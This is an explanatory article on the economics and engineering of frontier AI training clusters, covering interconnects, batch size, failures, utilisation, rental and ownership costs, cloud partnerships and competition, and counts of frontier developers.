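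A real replica has many chips, each with its own link, and each chip handles only its share of the parameters, which was about three billion in the Llama 3 run. Meta sent the gradients as 4-byte numbers and the updated parameters as 2-byte numbers. That comes to about 19 GB per chip, which takes 0.4 seconds of a six-second step to transfer, and some of the transfer can overlap with the backward pass. If each of the 16,384 chips had had a 100-megabit connection instead, the exchange would have taken 25 minutes per step, about 250 times as long as the arithmetic. The developer would have had the same computing power but could have used it for this run only with methods that exchange updates much less often.

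### Scale-up domains

Tensor and expert parallelism need links much faster than 400 gigabits per second. Chip makers provide these links within a scale-up domain, a group of chips joined so closely that they work almost as one large chip. A slower network, called the scale-out network, connects the domains.

In Nvidia's H100 generation, a domain is usually one server with eight chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 puts 72 chips in a rack. According to *LatentMoE* (2026), each can send 900 GB per second to the others, 18 times as much as one of the links in Llama 3's cluster. Google builds much larger domains. Its TPU 8t, a training chip announced in 2026, comes in "superpods" of 9,600 chips, according to Google Cloud. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* reports that each chip has 19.2 terabits per second of bandwidth inside the pod and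 400 gigabits per second outside it, a ratio of 48 to 1.

The size of the domain determines how large a model can be trained without sending its heaviest traffic over the slower links. At 16 bytes per parameter, the 640 GB of memory in an H100 server can hold the training state of a 40-billion-parameter model. A superpod has two petabytes, enough for 125 trillion parameters.

Nvidia and Google also wire their chips together differently. In an NVL72 rack, switches connect every chip to every other, which suits the unpredictable traffic of expert parallelism. *LatentMoE* describes spreading a model's experts over 64 chips so that their traffic stays within the rack. In Google's pods, each chip has direct links to its nearest neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, and data for a distant chip has to pass through others. This lets Google join thousands of chips without a switch between every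 pair, but it slows traffic across the pod.

Domain size also matters for reasoning models, which developers train partly by having the model write long solutions and rewarding the correct ones. The model writes one token at a time, and much more slowly if its parameters are spread over many small domains. For this reason, *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* judged that only Google and OpenAI clearly had frontier amounts of compute in large domains in 2025. Anthropic relied heavily on Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, whose domains were only slightly larger than the H100's. It has stayed among the leading developers, which suggests that a developer can work around small domains, although Anthropic also had access to other chips. Outside Google, the largest domain by number of chips was then Huawei's CloudMatrix 384.

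Outside the domain, distance still matters. Meta's Llama 3 cluster let chips communicate at full speed within pods of 3,072, but the links between pods had only a seventh of the capacity needed for all chips to communicate at full speed at once. In the network that Salpekar and colleagues describe, which joins about 100,000 chips in several buildings, a message to another rack takes seven times as long as one within the rack, a message to another zone of the same building 15 times as long, and one to another building 30 times as long. The engineers therefore use tensor parallelism over the shortest links, pipeline parallelism over longer ones, and data parallelism between buildings. Google instead designed its newest network around the training, deriving the bandwidth targets from what trillion-parameter models require, according to its *Our eighth generation TPUs*.

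### Amdahl's law and the critical batch size

Amdahl's law applies to the chips of a cluster as it does to the cores of one chip. If a share s of the work has to run in sequence, N chips speed it up by a factor of

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

| Share that has to run in sequence | Speed-up with 16,384 chips | Speed-up with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 940 | 990 |
| 0.01% | 6,200 | 9,100 |
| 0.001% | 14,100 | 50,000 |

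If one part in ten thousand of the job has to run in sequence, six times as many chips make it less than 1.5 times as fast. If one part in a thousand does, the extra 84,000 chips barely speed it up.

Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size, and developers avoid its worst effects by enlarging the job. A wider layer or a bigger batch gives every chip more arithmetic to do between exchanges of data with other chips. The layers and the training steps still have to run in order. A bigger batch can reduce the number of steps, because it makes the gradient more accurate and so allows a larger adjustment to the model at each step. Once the gradient is accurate enough, enlarging the batch further does little to reduce the number of steps.

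In 2018, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a formula for this, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use in their model. With a batch of b tokens,

progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + B ÷ b)

where B is the critical batch size. When b is much smaller than B, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress. When b equals B, a step achieves half of the maximum, so the run needs twice the minimum number of steps. If the developer then makes the batch ten times larger and uses ten times as many chips to process it, the number of steps falls only from 2 to 1.1 times the minimum. Training finishes 1.8 times as fast and uses 5.5 times as much compute.

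The critical batch size grows during training because a better model's remaining errors are subtler and take more examples to detect. Meta raised the batch size from 4 million tokens to 8 million and then 16 million during the Llama 3 run. How fast the critical batch size grows from one generation of models to the next is uncertain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's theoretical estimate is that it grows as the sixth root of training compute, while DeepSeek found something close to the cube root. For a run with a thousand times the compute, the batch would be about three times as large under the first estimate and about ten times as large under the second.

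When Meta doubled its chips from 8,192 to 16,384 without increasing the batch size, the number of passages per replica halved from 32 to 16, and utilisation fell from 43% to 41%. The larger cluster was nearly 1.9 times as fast. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026), a former architect of training clusters at Microsoft, extends this kind of result much further, writing that a model that takes a month on 10,000 chips would take three days on 100,000. That can be true for a developer who starts well below the critical batch size, but it cannot go on indefinitely, because in the formula each further tenfold increase saves less time than the last.

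### Bandwidth and latency

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these constraints in a simulation to find the largest run that a developer could finish in three months. The first limit they found is bandwidth. Splitting a matrix multiplication into smaller blocks reduces the arithmetic per block faster than the data. Halving a block in all three dimensions cuts its operations to an eighth but its data only to a quarter, so the chip has to move twice as much data per operation. On an H100, square blocks with fewer than about 900 numbers on a side leave the arithmetic units idle while data arrives from memory, and links between servers are far slower than memory.

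With the H100 and its usual network, they estimate that utilisation starts to fall noticeably in runs above about 10^28 FLOP. Such a run was about a hundred times larger than any at the time, and they expected developers to reach that size around late 2027. Bigger runs are possible but waste more of the hardware. When bandwidth is the limit, ten times as many chips give only about five times the speed. Faster links between servers, which Nvidia already sold, would raise the threshold to about 10^30 FLOP, and larger scale-up domains such as the NVL72 also help.

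The second limit is latency, the delay before any data arrives, which buying more chips does not reduce. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication, including communication. Under their simplifications, a model with 100 layers needs 400 multiplications in sequence per step, which takes 3.6 milliseconds. A 90-day run has time for about 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on 8.6 × 10^15 tokens. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, so the model could have 430 trillion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, the run would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

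Epoch AI put the same limit at between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. If developers could double the batch size without losing efficiency, the limit would be four times as high. But even the lower figures are so far above the 10^26 FLOP of the earlier example that data movement cannot explain why so few organisations train frontier models today. Data movement makes large runs hard to engineer, and in a few years it may make them inefficient for everyone.

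### When chips fail

Meta's Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day period, or about one every three hours. Faulty chips and their memory caused about half, software bugs caused 54, and network switches and cables caused 35. Because the training was synchronous, one broken chip could force the whole job to restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. Only three interruptions needed significant manual work, and automation handled the rest. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

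If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every 30 minutes. But proportional scaling is only a rough guide. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for 1,024-chip jobs at Meta, only about three times as long as in the Llama 3 run, which used 16 times as many chips. A later Meta run on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. At eight chips per server, that rate would mean one interruption every 50 minutes for 100,000 chips. Salpekar and colleagues give a figure of one failure every 18 minutes for a cluster of that size, which is worse than either projection.

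Restarting also takes longer on a larger cluster. Just setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A full restart took up to ten minutes, which left eight of every 18 minutes (44%) for training.

Salpekar and colleagues restarted only the replica with the broken chip while the others continued. The recovering replica copies the model's current state from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero for one step, so it ends up with the same parameters as the rest. In a test with 98,000 chips, the stall fell from ten minutes to three and effective training time rose to 80%. The batch varies slightly whenever a replica is missing. This did not noticeably harm the model in experiments with 256 chips, but the team had to extrapolate from those to the full cluster.

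Chips that produce wrong numbers without crashing are harder to deal with. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. The team traced 37 interruptions from such numerical errors to seven servers, and finding the cause took several hours to several days each time. Google has estimated that such an error occurred every week or two while it was training its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

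### Why the same chips do more for some developers

All these losses reduce how much training a developer gets from its chips. ByteDance reached 55% utilisation on 12,288 chips, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), but many developers get far less. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, by Nvidia engineers (Pedersen, Ahn et al., 2026), found that training on a group of the company's own clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, when 35% to 50% counts as healthy. Some developers may not know their true figure. One job reported 54%, but counters on the chips showed 26%, because the software had miscounted the operations in an unusual model design. The summary of a December post by NVIDIA (2026) gives an average of 17.2% for language-model training and 30% to 40% for the best runs. The Information reported that Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, had about 500,000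 Nvidia chips and a utilisation of around 11%.

Averages like these include small experiments and poorly tuned jobs, so they probably understate how well the largest runs do. Even the best runs lose time to steps that involve little arithmetic. In training BERT, an early language model, matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the running time.

Low utilisation is expensive. The 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP that needs 32,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need 75,000 at 17.2% and 117,000 at 11%. Developers can lose part of the advantage of high utilisation before training starts, by choosing a model that looks efficient only when hardware time is ignored. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compared mixture-of-experts designs in runs of up to about 10^22 FLOP. For a given number of operations, a design that used fewer parameters per token was ahead for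 much of the training. When the comparison included the hardware time each design wasted, another design was ahead by the later part of the run.

Mixing chips of different speeds can also slow training. According to Tom's Hardware, citing a report by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, Colossus 1 contains about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 of the related H200s and 20,000 GB200s because xAI installed whatever it could get. In synchronous training, unless the software gave the faster chips more of the work, they would have to wait for the slower ones.

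Some of the necessary software is free, such as Nvidia's open-source Megatron Core, which developers have used on clusters of up to thousands of chips. For larger clusters, Meta had to write much of its own. It modified Nvidia's communication library and built a separate program for exchanging gradients between replicas. It also wrote an emulator that ran parts of the training system on ordinary processors, so that engineers could look for bugs before the cluster was ready. Using the emulator, they found that determining which replicas were healthy would take nine seconds per step with 100,000 chips. They reduced this to 0.7 seconds, and later measured the same delay on the real cluster.

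Few people have experience with such runs. Lockwood, who supported a very large one at Microsoft, recalls that the chips, network cards and other parts were all new, so they failed in ways nobody had seen before, and specialists had to watch the run around the clock. Lockwood concludes that developers no longer need giant clusters, because smaller, better-designed models have made progress more cheaply. Lockwood's evidence includes a couple of dozen training runs on moderately sized clusters, but it isn't clear how many were run by frontier developers, whose largest sites have kept growing.

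With practice, Meta greatly reduced the training time it lost to failures. When it trained OPT-175B on 992 Nvidia chips of an earlier generation, it had more than 40 interruptions in two weeks. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that failures took up 56% of the time. For Llama 3, Meta used over 16 times as many chips but lost less than 10% of the time, and interruptions per chip fell by a factor of about six. It lost only 3% to 5% on the later run with 32,000 chips, but when it moved to about 100,000, its earlier methods again left more than half of the time unused.

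## What a frontier cluster costs, and who owns and rents one

A developer pays for its chips even while they wait for repairs or for data from other chips, so any loss of efficiency raises the cost. At 40% utilisation, the 10^26 FLOP run takes 69.4 million H100-hours. A developer can rent those hours or buy 32,000 chips and construct a building for them.

### Renting the chips

Rental prices for the same chip differ by a factor of eight. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists H100s at $1.38 an hour on the cheapest marketplaces and about $11.06 at Google Cloud without a long contract. Completed rentals are a better guide than advertised prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals at neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips, was $2.74 an hour in mid-October.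 The median advertised price that week, from 36 listings, was $3.53.

| Type of price in 2026 | Per H100-hour | Bill for 69.4 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest marketplace offers (July) | $1.38 | $96 million |
| Completed neocloud rentals (October) | $2.74 | $190 million |
| Median advertised price (October) | $3.53 | $245 million |
| Google Cloud list price (July) | $11.06 | $768 million |

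At 17.2% utilisation, the average that NVIDIA gave, the run would cost about $440 million at the October index price.

It may also be hard to find 32,000 linked H100s for three months. Amazon's clusters of H100s and H200s go up to 20,000 chips. In early December, Elon Musk said that rents were rising sharply for large clusters with fast links and falling for smaller systems, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026). Musk's company SpaceX rents out such clusters and benefits if customers believe this, but one of its contracts does suggest that large clusters cost more per chip. From October 2026, Google was to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). That is about $11.50 per chip-hour. If the chips are Blackwells, as Epoch presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent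 hour, and the example run would cost $315 million.

The final training run is a small part of what a frontier developer spends. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, which would pay for 42 of the example runs at the October index price. That money also covered experiments, failed attempts and several models. A company that could afford only the final run would have to succeed on its first attempt, without experiments.

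### Buying the cluster

Pilz and colleagues put the hardware cost of Colossus 1 at about $7 billion in March 2025. It had 200,000 chips, so each cost about $35,000 including its share of the servers and the network. The chip itself is about $26,000 of that. Colossus 1 needed about 300 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, and at that rate 32,000 chips need 48 MW. The estimate below assumes that a building with its power supply and cooling costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt.

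| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32,000 × $26,000 | $0.83 billion |
| Servers and network | 32,000 × $9,000 | $0.29 billion |
| Building, power supply and cooling | 48 MW × $10–15 million | $0.48–0.72 billion |
| Total | | $1.6–1.8 billion |

Newer chips would probably be somewhat cheaper for the same capacity. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure "costs about $50 billion" (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, *Adding It Up*, 2026). Epoch rates the GB200, a Blackwell chip, at 2.53 H100-equivalents and about 2.1 kilowatts, including the equipment around it. A buyer would need about 12,600 of them for the same capacity, drawing 26 MW, which would cost $1.3 billion at Huang's price. Huang's figure is round and his company sells the chips, but it is in the same range as the estimate above.

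At the October index price, buying a cluster therefore costs seven to nine times as much as renting one for a single run. The buyer keeps the cluster, so the comparison depends on what else the buyer can use it for.

### Why an owner has to keep the cluster busy

Suppose the owner borrows $1.7 billion at 10% interest and pays it back over five years, by which time the chips will be well behind the newest ones. The payments come to $448 million a year. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds at most $34 million. The cost of an hour of useful work is then

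cost per chip-hour = $482 million ÷ (32,000 × 8,760 × share of hours in use)

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

| Share of hours in use | Cost per chip-hour |
|---|---|
| 100% | $1.72 |
| 75% | $2.29 |
| 63% | $2.74 |
| 50% | $3.44 |
| 25% (one 90-day run a year) | $6.97 |

Owning costs less than renting at the October price only if the chips are busy more than 63% of the time. Staff and repairs would raise that threshold, while a building that lasts longer than five years would lower it. Switching the cluster off saves little, because electricity is only 7% of the yearly cost. The owner has already committed the rest and can recover it only by using the chips or finding someone else who wants them.

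Companies with other work for their chips have an advantage, because they can move chips to that work when a training run ends. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity goes to Google Cloud, which sells computing to outside customers and runs Google's models for businesses. Epoch roughly estimates that Meta uses about half of its capacity for the systems that choose posts and advertisements. A company that only trained large models would leave its chips idle until the next run was ready.

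Google also pays less for each chip-hour because it designs its own TPUs and pays no margin to a cloud company. Epoch infers, partly from estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that an H100-equivalent hour costs Google under $1. The example run would then cost Google less than $70 million.

SpaceX, which owns the Memphis clusters, also rents them to competitors. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Six months' rent exceeds the hardware cost of Colossus 1, although the rent also covers part of the newer site.

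By late November this business looked less secure. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, described Anthropic handing back chips and SpaceX cutting its hourly rent for a Blackwell from $15.50 to about $11. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden oversupply. Owners with idle chips compete for the same tenants, so renting out those chips earns the least when many owners need to do it.

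Rents still rose over 2026 as a whole. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, contrasts this with the falling price developers charge per token. Customers are using more AI, but their spending has slowed sharply. Developers thus pay more for computing and earn less per token, which makes a large commitment to chips riskier whether they own or rent them.

Renting shifts the sunk cost to the cloud company only if the contract is short, and short contracts are expensive. According to Cape Fear Advisors, contracts of three to six months brought CoreWeave about $40 million a year per megawatt of AI computing. Five-year contracts paid only $9.7 million to $18.7 million, not far above the cost of building the capacity, which is $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year when spread over five years. For the 26 MW of newer chips in the example, a five-year contract would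 total between $1.3 billion and $2.5 billion, so a developer that wants the lower rate has to commit about as much money as a buyer.

Some AI startups seem to regret renting computing capacity. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say startups are quietly looking for others to take capacity they have rented.

### How fast the costs have grown

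Pilz and colleagues find that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 1.9× a year. If that continues, the largest machine in June 2030 will cost about $200 billion, contain 2 million chips and need 9 GW of power. They think companies could probably find the money and the chips, but 9 GW at one site would be more than any existing industrial facility needs.

The cost of a training run has grown faster, at 3.5× a year by Epoch's estimate. Longer runs explain part of the difference, since training time has grown 1.4× a year, and multiplying that by 1.9 gives 2.7. Developers may also have used a bigger share of each machine for their largest runs, but the two estimates cover different samples, so the remaining gap may not mean much. To keep up with 3.5× yearly growth, a developer whose largest run costs $190 million today would need to spend $8 billion on one three years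 from now.

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a company has to commit to land, power and construction well before it knows how good its next model will be or how many people will pay for it. Chips and power also have to arrive together. When SpaceXAI planned to add 660,000 chips in 2026, for a total of nearly 1.44 million, it was also building a 1.2 GW power plant to bring them fully online (Morales, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*).

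Few companies can spend on this scale from their own profits. The main ones are the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in most counts, Oracle. In 2025, Microsoft's capital spending was about $110 billion, Google's $90 billion and Meta's $72 billion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the hyperscalers' combined capital spending at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, almost exactly what it had projected in February. On the same trend, they would spend $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. The 2026 figure would pay for about 450 of the example clusters, though not all of it goes to AI, since Amazon's total includes warehouses, for example.

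Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds that capital spending now takes up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the construction. Worldwide investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world economic output.

### Who owns the chips

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the largest share, about a quarter, or five million H100-equivalents, and Meta had about a tenth. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead to its TPUs, which made up about three quarters of its capacity.

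No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI has to infer who owns them. It estimates the number of chips sold from chip makers' revenue and typical prices, then divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, reports that its largest four or five customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue, but not how much each one buys. Epoch relies on financial analysts for those figures, and they estimate that Microsoft accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data-center sales made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, so Microsoft's share of those sales was about 21%.

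Epoch then checks the shares against each company's spending. Analysts' figures put Meta at 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have been a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing capital spending, which seems unlikely for a company investing heavily in AI. Epoch therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies and estimates the Memphis clusters from what is operating there.

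The hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales changed little over this period, so much of the rise from 63% to 71% probably came from chips they designed themselves. Google's stock of TPUs roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total capacity tripled.

Epoch AI's estimates leave out chips smuggled into China and the relatively few that Meta and Microsoft have designed for themselves. Some data centers have several owners, whom Epoch informally treats as one. A sizeable minority of chips are in an "Other" category, for which Epoch has no full breakdown. Epoch mostly counts chips when the maker records the sale, which can be weeks or months before they start running. It put total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which 12 million to 16 million may have been in operation. These limitations make small differences between companies unreliable, but are unlikely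 to change the finding that five companies own most of the world's capacity.

### From public to private machines

Governments and universities used to own a much larger share of this equipment. In a dataset compiled by Pilz and colleagues, companies owned about 40% of the computing power of AI supercomputers in 2019 and 80% in 2025. The public sector's share fell below 20%, and public-private partnerships hold the small remainder. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. The true public share may be even lower, because public laboratories usually announce their machines and companies often do not.

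The leading public machines became 1.9× as fast each year, while the leading company machines became 2.7× as fast. Over six years, that difference widens the gap between them eightfold. In 2019 the leading machine in the dataset was Summit, a government machine. Six years later it was Colossus, which a private company had built mainly to train its own chatbot.

Universities can no longer afford the largest training runs, but they can still train smaller models. At $2.74 an hour, a $1 million research grant pays for 365,000 H100-hours, or about half a percent of the example run. At 40% utilisation, that is 5 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3, trained on 300 billion tokens, took about 3 × 10^23, so a university group can now afford a run that probably only a well-funded company would have attempted in 2020. A group that owns 300 H100s, a large cluster for a university, would need 26 years to complete the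 example run.

Academics can still design methods and test them on small models, or study open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They cannot easily check whether a result holds at the scale of a frontier run, or repeat a company's frontier-scale experiment. For that work, they depend on a company's cooperation or on time on a government machine shared with researchers in other fields.

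### Who uses the chips

Chip ownership is a poor guide to who trains frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI laboratories use. Epoch AI (2026) separately estimates the computing capacity available for research, training and inference at the five developers it believes have the most.

| Developer | End of 2024, H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Main source of chips in 2025 |
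|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 million | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 million | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 0.21 million | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 million | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
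| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 0.20 million | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Its own sites in Memphis |

Together the five had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of the world total if 16 million were running. Most of the rest went to other uses, including recommendation systems, smaller developers' language models, and models for images, video or biology.

The quality of the evidence varies a lot from row to row. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 GW of power capacity, which Epoch converted into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. As a check, Epoch also worked back from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and got 1.64 million chips, close to the first result. For Anthropic, the main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's cloud bill was only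 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have paid less per chip or added much of its capacity late in the year, but the memo may also be unreliable because it came from a competitor.

The DeepMind figure depends on how Google divides its chips. Epoch estimates that DeepMind's models use about 35% of the half that goes to Google Cloud and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. Both percentages involve a lot of guesswork, and Epoch calls its estimate for Meta's laboratory "vibe-sy", so the order of the top three is uncertain.

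The five developers' combined computing capacity grew 4.2-fold in 2025, while the world's total tripled, so their share rose. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend $6 billion in the second quarter alone, nearly as much as in all of 2025.

Much of the leading developers' recent growth has come from taking a larger share of the world's chips, so they cannot outgrow the rest of the industry for long. In one of Epoch's illustrations, OpenAI and Anthropic begin with 20% of the world's computing capacity and quadruple their own capacity every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they could keep quadrupling their capacity only if the whole industry grew as fast, which Epoch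 calculates would require capital spending to more than double every year.

### The cloud as a way to the frontier

OpenAI and Anthropic are strong evidence that a company can reach the frontier without owning a data center. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 1.9 GW of capacity. The hardware alone would have cost about $44 billion at Colossus 1's price per gigawatt, and the complete sites would have cost $95 billion at Huang's figure. OpenAI's cloud bill for the year was $16.3 billion. Renting let it grow faster than its own finances would have allowed, because Microsoft, Oracle and others had already raised the money and built the data centers.

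Smaller companies can also rent a frontier cluster if investors back them. Reflection AI, a startup that develops models, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing power. If it pays the same rate as Google, it can rent about 45,000 H100-equivalents, more than the example run needs. But most startups can't raise anywhere near $1.8 billion a year.

But the suppliers also compete with their customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic while DeepMind develops rival models, and SpaceX rents out Colossus while its own laboratory trains models elsewhere in Memphis. When chips are scarce, these suppliers must decide how many to keep for themselves. Several suppliers have also invested in their customers, which gives them a reason to want those customers to succeed but also a claim on their earnings.

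The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, examined three of these relationships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Its staff published the results in January 2025 in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The cloud companies had rights to a share of the developers' revenue or profits, and some also had rights to be consulted on decisions or to be the exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud, so much of the money came back to the investor as sales.

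FTC staff worried that these deals could make it harder for other developers to get chips and engineers, and more expensive for the partners to switch clouds. The cloud companies also received confidential technical and business information that their competitors could not get. The report was a study and did not find that anyone had broken the law.

Some developers have since become less dependent on a single cloud provider. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive provider, but in January 2025 it accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead, and in October 2025 it gave up that right too. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic added CoreWeave and SpaceX to its suppliers. A developer with several suppliers can bargain with them, and no single one can stop its training.

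The financial ties have lasted better than the exclusivity. In the same October 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft, which kept about 27% of the company. Cloud companies also sell access to the labs' models and share the income with the labs. Anthropic reportedly gives them about half of its gross margin on those sales, in payments that came to $360 million in 2025, or 8% of Anthropic's revenue.

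Competition authorities elsewhere have struggled to apply merger law to these partnerships. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since taken outright control, so there was no new merger to investigate. The authority said this did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. It had earlier decided it could not review Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic under the same rules.

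In July 2025 the same authority found that competition in the UK cloud market as a whole was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of customer spending, and fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. The authority blamed technical obstacles and the fees that clouds charge for moving data out, among other things, and recommended an investigation that could lead to special rules for both companies. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should come under the EU's rules for digital gatekeepers.

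Those findings apply more to ordinary cloud customers than to frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have added suppliers quickly because each is among the largest buyers of AI computing, and cloud companies compete for their contracts. A new developer has much less bargaining power. It can rent a cluster if it has the money, but to get a low price it has to commit for years, possibly to a supplier that trains competing models.

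## How many developers can reach the frontier

A new developer that can afford a cluster faces five, eight or 47 competitors, depending on the definition of the frontier. The figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026); the OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*; and Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast based on training compute.

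| What one counts | Earlier | Latest | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the most computing power | | 5 (end of 2025) | |
| Developers offering the best quality for some price | 2 (three years before) | 8 (April 2026) | |
| Developers of language models | 9 (January 2024) | 47 (April 2026) | |
| Language models on offer | 22 (January 2024) | 453 (April 2026) | |
| Models above 10^25 FLOP | | about 30 (April 2025) | 103–306 by the end of 2028 |
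| Models above 10^26 FLOP | | 2 (April 2025) | 45–148 by the end of 2028 |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest run | | | 6–35 a year until 2028 |

### Counting developers

The five developers with the most computing power are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Epoch chose to study five, so the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. A developer with a tenth of the capacity of SpaceXAI, the smallest of them, could finish the example run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The list therefore shows who could train the very largest models, but it leaves out other companies that could train a good one.

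The OECD counts eight developers on what it calls the AI Economic Frontier. A developer is on the frontier if at least one of its models has the lowest price per token for its level of quality, so a small, cheap model can qualify as easily as the most capable one. The eight include large technology companies and newer AI specialists from the United States and China. A developer typically stays on the frontier for only a few months.

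That turnover is good evidence of competition for customers. The OECD's quality-adjusted index of language-model prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. The OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic, because entry is expensive and most developers depend on the same few suppliers of chips and cloud services. It also warns that AI agents use far more tokens per task, so a customer's bill can rise even as the price per token falls.

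Counting developers by capability alone gives a number in between. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In spring 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159, Google DeepMind's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. Three Chinese developers followed, Moonshot with 152 and Alibaba and Z.ai with 150 each. The frontier could include four developers or seven, and the uncertainty ranges overlap too much (Moonshot's runs from 148 to 159) to choose between those counts from the scores alone.

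### Counting models above a threshold

Kumar and Manning estimated how many models would exceed the fixed compute thresholds that governments have begun to write into rules. They first projected the world's total AI compute, which grows 4.1× a year in their median case. They assumed that training released models would use 40% of it in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

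In those years, the models in each tenfold size range used about ten times as much compute in total as those in the range below. Each model was also about ten times as large as those in the range below, so every range contained roughly the same number of models. The forecast is for about 15 models a year in the top range, which covers everything within a factor of ten of the largest run.

This explains why the two kinds of count behave differently. When the largest run is a hundred times a threshold, two ranges lie above the threshold and about 30 new models a year exceed it. When the largest run is a thousand times the threshold, about 45 do. More models therefore exceed a fixed threshold each year even if the group near the top never grows. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, while their median for the top range stays at 14 to 16 a year.

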